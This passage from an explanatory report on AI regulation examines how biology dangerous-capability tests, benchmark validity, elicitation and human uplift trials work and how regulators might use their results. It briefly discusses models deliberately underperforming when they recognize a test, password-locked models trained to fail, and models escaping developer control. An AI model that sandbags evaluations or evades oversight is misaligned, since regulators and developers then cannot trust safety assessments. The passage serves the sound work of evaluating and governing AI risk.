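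Kaplan's third objection is that a cap would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The pressure would be weaker if models that crossed the line only had to meet a standard. Larsen and colleagues support perplexity limits as one part of a larger system, but they think further training alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human. A regulator could cover any model that crosses either a compute line or a perplexity line, which would include some models that one line alone would miss. Neither line would reliably separate two models that differ mainly in what they learned after pretraining, as GPT-4o and o3 do, so the regulator has to test what the finished models can do to tell them apart.

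## Checking whether a dangerous-capability test measures real danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Testers can't let the harm happen, so they give the model safer tasks and infer the danger from its results. They name a threat, identify an ability it requires, choose tasks that require the same ability, try to get the model's best performance, score it, and draw a conclusion about the danger. A mistake at any step can make the conclusion wrong.

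SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure practical knowledge of virology, especially the ability to work out why a laboratory experiment has failed. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in documents accompanying major releases.

### From a threat to a set of questions

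Suppose the threat is that someone with basic scientific training uses a model to grow and release a dangerous virus. This person might find written instructions but not know what to do when an experiment fails. If experts agree that most attempts would fail at that point, the test should measure whether the model can help with laboratory troubleshooting. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this a bottleneck assessment. A model that can't help the person get past the bottleneck adds little risk, even if it can answer many other biology questions.

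That reasoning fails if the attacker has another way past the bottleneck, such as recruiting a trained virologist. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that failure on a substitute task is reassuring only if success on it is necessary for the dangerous task. The opposite mistake is to assume that removing one obstacle removes them all. Ho and Berg (2025) cite virologists in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* who say that making synthetic viruses takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

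Testers can support their choice of which ability to measure by asking specialists who did not design the test to look for routes to the harm that don't require that ability. They can also study which steps held up past weapons programs. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends asking how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm, not just whether the model can complete a task.

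The next step is to choose the tasks. The original VCT has 322 questions, many with images, on subjects such as isolating viruses and growing tissue. Each question offers several statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones and no others. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative than two other common tests, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and LAB-Bench. Many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy resemble a science quiz. In part of LAB-Bench, models have to find errors that its designers planted in published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

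The VCT leaves out overtly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge that both an attacker and an ordinary virologist would need. Virologists who know the threat scenario could check whether the questions fit it by matching each question to a step in the scenario and listing the steps that have no questions.

### Content, criterion and construct validity

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) treat validity as how well the evidence supports a particular claim, so the same test can be valid for one claim and not for another. A high VCT score is good evidence that a model can answer similar questions, but much weaker evidence that a novice with the model could grow a virus, because that claim is further from what the testers measured. They also note that the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks (standardized tests for comparing models) among its indicators of systemic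 risk, and warn that classifying models this way could become meaningless if the benchmarks don't capture that risk.

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers everything relevant to the claim. The VCT covers much of what a virologist knows, but not the manual skill that comes from practice or the work of acquiring equipment. Coverage of loss of control is worse. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

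Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with a trusted outside measure or predict a result that matters. For the VCT, the obvious outside measure is success in the laboratory. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). Presumably most of them are competent at this kind of work, so a person can be good at it and still score 22%. A model that scores 44% is not necessarily twice as good. To find out what a difference in scores means in practice, researchers would have to check whether people who use higher-scoring models do better in the laboratory. The results of one laboratory trial have already diverged from the benchmark scores, and SecureBio itself calls the link between scores and real-world risk an open question.

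Researchers could run the same kind of check on general ability. Suppose two models have the same score on an index of benchmark results, but when an employer gives both models tasks from its staff's work and grades the results by hand, one averages 80% and the other 60%. The index doesn't reflect a difference that matters to this employer. Another employer's tasks might show a different gap, but a regulator who treated the two models as equal because of the index could be badly wrong about what they can do.

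Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Researchers can check it by comparing how different tests rank the same models. Tests of the same ability should produce similar rankings, and tests of different abilities should agree less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that shared a safety label, such as bias, often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks of supposedly different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely with each other as benchmarks of the same capability did. The accuracy score from BBQ, a popular test of bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, so a developer could raise a model's score by improving its reasoning without making it less biased.

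The evidence for the VCT is better but incomplete. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models also outperform PhD-level experts in the institute's own tests of laboratory troubleshooting, which suggests that the VCT result doesn't depend on one particular set of questions. If the VCT measures more than general ability, it should also rank models differently than tests of other subjects do. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides a small comparison. Among the 13 models that anyone can download and run, Kimi K3 came first on a molecular biology test but scored about six points below the leader, GLM-5.2, on the VCT. Chance or refusals could explain part of that difference.

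### Getting the model's best performance

A test can show that a model can do a dangerous task, but it can't show that the model is unable to, because a model that fails might succeed with better testing methods. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In one test, it exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave it better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A regulator who relied on the first result would have thought the model nearly harmless at this task.

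Refusals can hide an ability in the same way. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in a test on dangerous human pathogens, so its score would be below 10% if refusals counted as wrong answers. Yet on the few questions it answered, it did better than a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7% on the whole test. Those questions may have been easier than average, so its true ability is uncertain, but it was clearly not below 10%. Refusals are a safeguard that an attacker may get around, so testers should measure them separately from ability. OpenAI disabled its biological content filter for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, although the model itself could still refuse.

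To find out how much a model's failure on a test proves, testers can try their methods on a reference model known to have the ability being tested. They could use a model that has already shown the ability elsewhere, or train a model to do the task and then train it to fail unless the prompt contains a password. If their methods can't bring out the ability without the password, they might miss it in a new model too.

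Suppose that, before testing, a new model is equally likely to have or lack the dangerous ability. It then fails the test.

| How often the methods succeed on reference models | Chance that the new model has the ability anyway |
|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 95% | 5% |

A method as weak as the one in the first row hardly changes the odds. The calculation also assumes that the new model resembles the reference models. If the new model reasons differently, or recognizes the test and deliberately fails, a method that worked well on the reference models may not work as well on the new one.

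Barnett and Thiergart argue that when testing for misuse risk, testers only have to be better than attackers at bringing out a model's abilities, and don't have to find the limit of what it can do. Testers may have an advantage, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose it if attackers can download or steal the model. When testing for loss of control, being better than human attackers isn't enough, because a model acting on its own may use abilities that no human managed to bring out.

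### How much the set-up changes the score

A test result also depends on the software around the model, which controls what the model can see, remember and do. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize, the organization behind it, uses two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other uses an adapter designed by the model's developer, which can preserve the model's internal reasoning between steps and condense long histories.

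In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives that score for the adapted set-up. On the standard set-up, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar gap for an earlier version, which scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapter. If the law set a limit of 80% on a test like this, the choice of set-up would determine whether the model exceeded it.

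The set-up can even change which model is ahead. The results page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, slightly below GPT-6.2 Astra. But on the standard set-up, it scored 79%, almost nine points ahead of Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

Developers and testers disagree about which result is fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an older OpenAI model scored only 7.8% on the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI replied that a benchmark never measures a model alone. ARC Prize argued that its standard conditions are the fair way to compare models.

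Both arguments are reasonable because they apply to different questions. A regulator comparing two developers' models should test both under the same conditions, as SecureBio does for its public dashboard of biology scores. A regulator asking whether a model is dangerous should test it with the strongest set-up that an attacker could plausibly build or buy. If that set-up becomes available only after the model's release, the regulator needs to test the model again.

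### Scoring the answers

The VCT gives no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose each question has five statements and a test-taker judges each one independently. To get 22% of questions completely right, the test-taker must judge about 74% of statements correctly, and to get 52% right, about 88%. Random guessing would get about 3% of questions right. The gap between experts and leading models therefore looks much larger than it would if each statement counted separately.

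Small technical faults can also make a model seem to know less than it does. Reflection AI found that some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, which made the scoring software treat clear answers as missing. Its testers removed the sign before scoring. Reading a sample of failed answers by hand is an easy way to find such faults.

Too few questions can make a score imprecise. A score of 52% on 107 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way, if the questions are a random sample of those the testers could have asked. Repeating the test reduces the uncertainty from variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

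The VCT has an answer key, but tests with written answers or long tasks need a judge, and developers increasingly use other AI models for this. Agreement between two judges can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. Two judges who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. If two judges with the same pass rates agree 90% of the time, they have achieved only 44% of the possible improvement over chance. Caban found that 26 of the 55 papers on AI agents he surveyed reported no measure of agreement that corrected for chance. He proposes a minimum corrected agreement of 0.80, where 1 is perfect, for any score that decides whether a developer may release a model. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, concluded that their automatic grader needed more rigorous study.

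Even perfect agreement doesn't help if the tasks are bad. Caban cites an airline-booking test in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. He also suggests that errors multiply across stages. If a test keeps 70% of the useful information in task creation, 80% in user simulation and 75% in grading, only 42% remains. This is a rough model, and Caban could not measure the grading loss for any of the test configurations he examined. But the example shows why a regulator should check each stage as well as the final score.

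### What a high or low VCT score means

| Date | Questions | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Original 322, with images | 22.1% | o3 (OpenAI): 43.8%, ahead of 94% of the experts |
| April 2026 | Original 322, with images | None scored above the model | Pre-release GPT-5.5: 52.0% |
| November 2026 | 107 text-only questions from a revised version | 21.1% | GLM-5.2: 56.4%; Reflection AI's Beam: 52% |

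GLM-5.2's score in the last row shows that models anyone can download now answer these questions far better than the experts did. The score is higher than GPT-5.5's, but that row uses different questions, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.2 knows more virology.

Barnett and Thiergart trust successes more than failures because they are asking what the model can do. A score of 52% shows that it has a lot of practical knowledge, while a score of 10% may only mean that the testers did a poor job. This is compatible with Ho and Berg's view that low scores are reassuring and high scores are ambiguous, because Ho and Berg are asking whether the model is dangerous. A low score is reassuring if the testers did their job well and the attacker really needs this knowledge from the model. A high score removes one reason to think the model is safe, but it doesn't show that a novice could turn the answers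 into a weapon.

### The assumptions developers should defend

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers who use tests to argue that a model is safe should publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts. For a model that already exists, there are three:

- The testers have considered every way in which the model could cause serious harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks could not do the dangerous ones.
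- The testers have brought out the model's relevant abilities.

Developers also use tests to argue that it is safe to train the next model. They look for easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they find the easier ones. This argument requires the same three assumptions about the next model's dangers and the easier abilities, plus four more. The dangerous abilities must be impossible without the easier ones. The gap in training compute between the two must be wide enough for testers to notice the warning. The developer must track everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms, and its forecasts must be accurate.

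Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the three assumptions about existing models when the danger is misuse, if they have enough expert help. They see no current way to justify them when the danger is a model acting on its own, which may find routes to harm that humans overlook. They think regulators should stop development if the justification is inadequate. Since they also say that many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, a strict version of this rule might stop most frontier development. A milder version would let the developer continue but forbid it from citing the test as evidence of safety.

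### How tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it can't distinguish between them. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Hacking tests have the same problem, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). The article cites a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years are saturated within months.

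Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the process with a simple formula. The value of a question for comparing models is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z is how far the question has become predictable to them, from 0 to 1. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. In the simplest statistical model of test questions, the information that a question provides is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. A question that models get right half the time therefore provides about 25 times as much information as one they get right 99% of the time. As models improve, testers need harder questions, which only a few experts can write.

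Models can still score higher on the VCT. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information, but a set of difficult ones still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers thought relevant to real risks.

High scores on a saturated benchmark are still evidence that models have an ability, but the benchmark no longer produces the low scores that could have reassured a regulator. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that if progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

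Contamination, the z in the formula, happens when test questions or close copies get into a model's training data. The model may then remember an answer without being able to solve a similar problem. On a danger test, this produces false alarms. Developers can also manipulate scores deliberately. Testers can detect contamination by writing new questions of the same type and difficulty. If a model scores 52% on the old questions and 35% on the new ones, it has probably memorized some answers. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the live questions secret but publishing the procedures for writing and grading them, so outsiders can check the method without exposing the questions.

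### Using a test as a trigger or as a clearance

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people make biological or similar weapons. Ho and Berg reviewed the tests developers were using at the time and found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build such weapons. They still thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and nobody had better evidence against it.

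A trigger is a test result that requires extra safeguards, and a clearance is one that allows a developer to go without them. The same test can be good enough for one purpose and not for the other. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 9 of these and 36 of the 90 safe ones. If being flagged is a trigger, nine dangerous models get safeguards, and 36 safe ones get safeguards they don't need. If not being flagged is a clearance, 55 models go without safeguards and one of them is dangerous, a rate of almost 2%, which is far too high if the danger is a catastrophe.

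For a trigger, testers need to show that the success was genuine and that the ability plausibly matters to the threat. They don't need to cover every other threat or prove that the ability would lead to an attack. For a clearance, they need good coverage of the threats, evidence that attackers would need the tested abilities, strong efforts to bring out those abilities, and reliable scoring.

This advantage disappears if the law lets developers release any model that doesn't set off the alarm. The one dangerous model that the test missed would then be released without safeguards, just as it would if the test were used to clear models. A model that doesn't set off the alarm should therefore have to pass a more demanding assessment, unless there is other good evidence that it is harmless.

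A trigger also has to be set at a fixed level of ability. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", a category for models that do not materially expand the threat compared with similar downloadable models. But Beam scored more than twice as high as the experts on the VCT, so a trigger set at the experts' level would have required precautions. Comparing new models only with those already on the market would let equally dangerous models pass, which is the baseline problem described earlier.

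## Measuring how much a model helps someone cause harm

A dangerous-capability evaluation usually scores a model by itself. Catastrophic misuse also involves a person, who may misunderstand good advice or follow bad advice. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than a similar person can without it. Researchers typically measure it with a randomized trial, in which they give some participants a model, withhold it from the rest, and compare how many in each group complete a task. These trials provide no evidence about loss of control, because a model that escapes its developer is acting on its own rather than helping a person.

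### Differences, ratios and odds

If 5% of people succeed at a task without a model and 10% succeed with one, the uplift is 5 percentage points as a difference and 2 as a ratio. The two measures can rank the same results in opposite orders. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. In a cell-growing task, 69% of the model group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. In a task that involved measuring RNA, the figures were 10% and 7%. The uplift was larger for the cell-growing task as a difference (13.6 points against 3.8) but larger for the RNA task as a ratio (1.58 against 1.25).

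The difference is usually more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. In 1,000 attempts, a rise from 5% to 10% adds 50 successes, while a tenfold rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 adds only 0.09. Real attackers probably succeed much less often than participants in a trial. Nobody has shown that the ratio is the same for both groups, although a regulator might hope it is and prefer the ratio for that reason.

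Some studies report an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of success rates. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. The gap between the two measures grows as success becomes more common. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. That odds ratio would quadruple a success rate of 5%, to 20%, but would raise a success rate of 50% to 82%, which is less than double.

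### Choices that determine the result

An uplift figure depends on who gets the help, what the comparison group is allowed to use, which task participants attempt, how much time and training they have, and whether the model's safeguards are on. The table compares the studies by Hong and Zhang with an earlier Anthropic trial described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

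| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people with little laboratory experience | 57 people with little biology experience | Contractors, in groups of 8 to 10 |
| Comparison | Internet without AI | Internet without AI | Basic internet resources |
| Task | Laboratory work | Biology problems on a computer | A written plan for acquiring a biological weapon |
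| Time | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | Up to two days |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | On | Removed |

A result from one column can't replace a result from another. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a partly built ladder. A state laboratory already has equipment, materials and staff, and may need a model only for one specialized step. A novice lacks most of these resources, and a model can't supply the equipment. The same model can therefore give one attacker a lot of uplift and another almost none.

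### The Active Site trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public test of whether models help novices in a real laboratory. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with a goal for each task but no instructions.

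The model group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, including AI summaries in search results. The staff who graded the work didn't know which group it came from. The tasks were low-risk stand-ins for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

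Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results for single tasks were slightly more favorable to the models.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
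| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Every interval includes 1, so chance could explain any of these differences. The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the model group succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of the internet group, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But this was one of several comparisons, and excluding people who dropped out can make the groups less alike.

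Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task fails all its steps. In an analysis designed after they had the results, they combined all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The best reading is probably that the models helped a little. The trial is much better evidence against a fivefold improvement than against a small one.

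### Why the online study found more uplift

Zhang and colleagues gave their novices questions from eight sets of biology problems. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22% for experts. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert results. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, which suggests that the novices sometimes rejected or spoiled correct answers.

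The results may differ because participants can copy a correct answer from a screen but have to carry out a laboratory procedure by hand. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a physical technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The model group also used the models unevenly, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot a problem.

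Bad advice seems to have mattered too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalyzed the model group's notebooks and conversations for the DNA task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Only 29 people used both the right materials and method in their last attempt, so up to 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded (12 of 29). The original analysis recorded 56 people as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made the work by hand look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones.

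Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial might find more uplift. But newer models still make other mistakes. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests planning for similar DNA work, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 27% of the protocol tasks. Its failed plans typically looked complete, and a novice would struggle to catch the errors because seeing them required already knowing the work.

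One part of the online study also shows how much the comparison group matters. On a long virology problem, people with internet access but no models scored 58%, and people with models scored 53%. The researchers had given everyone the paper the problem was based on, so the group without models already had much of what a model could have helped them find.

### Novices or experts

Several known attackers had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a government biodefense researcher. Experts can also ask better questions and catch wrong answers, so they may benefit from a new model long before novices do. On this view, a regulator who waits for a trial to show that a model helps novices will act too late. The main counterargument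 is that novices far outnumber experts.

Whether a model adds more risk by helping novices or experts depends on how many of each would attempt an attack and how much the model would help them. Suppose 200 novices are trying, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. Two trained biologists are also trying, and the model raises each one's chance from 10% to 15%. The model multiplies the novices' chance by five and the biologists' by only 1.5, but it adds 0.08 expected successful attacks by novices and 0.10 by biologists. With 300 novices, the novices would account for more of the increase. Nobody has reliable figures for either group, so a standard should cover both.

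The evidence on how much models help trained people comes mostly from developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, participants in a virology trial wrote plans that graders scored from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.27 without a model and 0.68 with the most capable version of Mythos Preview. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. If one critical failure is enough to ruin a plan, a person's score could more than double while their chance of success stayed near zero. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a companion summary, reports that specialists who probed the model gave it a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, and none gave it the highest rating.

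Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons, but it was much less sure than it had been about earlier models. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the next version, Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mostly on specialists' judgements of the model's advice. Specialists can notice weaknesses that a multiple-choice test would miss, but another panel might well judge the same advice differently.

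Laboratory trials would be harder to run with experts than with novices. Luca Righetti, one of the Active Site trial's two senior authors, writes for METR that experts are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define, and dangerous research needs closer oversight. Experts also differ from each other more than novices do. Researchers could partly solve this by having each expert do one task with a model and a similar task without it, then comparing that expert's two results. Zhang and colleagues did this with ten of their novices.

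### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ is the rate with it. The constant 7.85 gives the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
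|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 72 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,468 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |

A slightly more exact formula raises the first figure to about 75, almost exactly the size of each Active Site group. That trial could probably have detected a fourfold increase from 5%, but reliably detecting a doubling would have required nearly six times as many people. The last row shows that a doubling is harder to detect when success is rarer.

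Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates, of 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated that, at the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A small trial can therefore easily find no significant uplift even when the model does help. A result is significant only if chance would rarely produce it when the model makes no difference. The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with models that cut the success rate by three-quarters and with models that more than double it. If two more people in the model group had completed the core tasks, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. A developer that cites this trial as proof of no uplift makes the same mistake as one that cites a short record without catastrophes as proof of safety.

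### Cost and delay

Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. At the same cost per person, a trial with 432 people in each group would cost about $10.7 million. A frontier developer could afford that, but Righetti thinks the bigger obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such trials. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year.

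Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 in August, with a few weeks left, so the results reflect a changing mix of models. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, developers had released newer models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still cites this trial and the one by Zhang and colleagues for its evidence on laboratory and digital work. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

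Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a law requiring a full trial before every release would delay each one by months. Righetti instead proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. A regulator could then learn how much uplift a given test score corresponds to, although one laboratory trial provides only one data point.

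This plan depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds unexpected uplift, a developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model people have already downloaded. Downloadable models may therefore need stronger evidence before release.

### The moving baseline

A RAND-led paper (abstract on the website of the testing company Signature Science, 2026) defines uplift studies as measuring how AI changes human performance relative to a status quo. The status quo now includes AI, so the result depends on which baseline is used. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 15% with a model that anyone can download, and 20% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points over the internet alone, but only 5 over the downloadable model.

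With a moving baseline, small increases can also add up. Suppose a rule forbids any model from doubling the success rate of its predecessor, and each new model multiplies that rate by 1.4. Every model passes, yet after five releases the rate has risen from 5% to 27%.

SB 53 partly avoids this problem by excluding other foundation models from its baseline for information, much as the Active Site trial barred its internet-only group from using them. But the comparison gets more artificial each year. Researchers have to block AI in search engines and keep participants from using it elsewhere, and in 2025 four people in the internet group still admitted using it occasionally. Web pages written by AI are harder to block, and people who have used AI for years may be worse at searching without it.

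A regulator could ask for a new model to be compared with both the internet without AI and the best downloadable model. The first comparison would show how far models as a whole have raised the danger, and the second would show how much danger the regulator could prevent by restricting the new one. If the first figure is high and the second is near zero, restricting the new model will achieve little, and money spent on screening DNA orders or preparing vaccines might do more good.

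### Could a court apply these tests?

Under SB 53, a weapons risk counts as catastrophic only if the model provides "expert-level assistance". A court could interpret this phrase in at least three ways, with different results.

- The model's answers are as good as an expert's. Leading models have met this test on virology questions since 2025.
- The person who gets the help performs as well as an expert. Novices with models did so on three of the four problem sets that Zhang and colleagues could compare, but the Active Site trial had no expert group.
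- The model can replace an expert throughout a weapons project. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is close to this reading, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it.

After an attack, a court could probably judge the help a model gave by reading the attacker's saved conversations and asking specialists whether a competent expert would have given the same help, much as courts do in medical malpractice cases. Before a release, there is no attacker and there are no conversations to read, so the court would have to predict how well unknown people would use the model. Each side could find a respectable study to support its prediction.

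A rule that a model must not double the success rate can't be applied until it specifies the people, the task, the time and the baseline. Even then, the Active Site trial would not settle whether the mid-2025 models complied, because its interval for the ratio of success rates with and without a model includes values both below and above 2. The outcome would depend on whether the rule required proof of compliance or proof of a violation.

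A limit stated as a difference could give a clearer result from the same data. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups ran from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points. If the rule allowed an increase of up to 10 points on the core tasks, the trial would be good evidence that the models complied. But 10 points is a huge allowance if success in the trial resembles success in an attack. The risk budgets discussed earlier could limit a model to adding as little as 1 in 100,000 to a group's chance of acquiring a weapon, which is 10,000 times smaller and too small for any trial of a practical size to detect.

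Expert witnesses would also disagree about what a given uplift means. Before the Active Site results came out, forecasters and specialists predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. Righetti reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk after the results came out. But Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that novices' lack of laboratory experience is little reassurance, because they think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills.

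The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. They therefore didn't expect the trial's ratio to carry over to the real world. Their forecasts moved closer together after they saw each other's estimates and the results of the wet lab trial they had tried to predict, which suggests that more trials could narrow the disagreement.

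Much of the evidence may also be secret. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute examined seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. Developers have good reason to withhold some details, because a full account of which advice worked could help an attacker. Zhang and colleagues left out operational details, and Active Site had an advisory board approve publication. A law could require developers to give regulators the complete results in confidence, and a judge could review them in a closed session. But outside scientists could not then check the analysis the way Rodriguez and colleagues did when they found that many participants recorded as having the right materials had used the wrong ones.

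## Testing whether a model is honest and stays under human control

Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model's help. The risk of losing control of a model also depends on what it does by itself, such as whether it reports its actions truthfully and stops when its operators tell it to. These tendencies are harder to measure than abilities.

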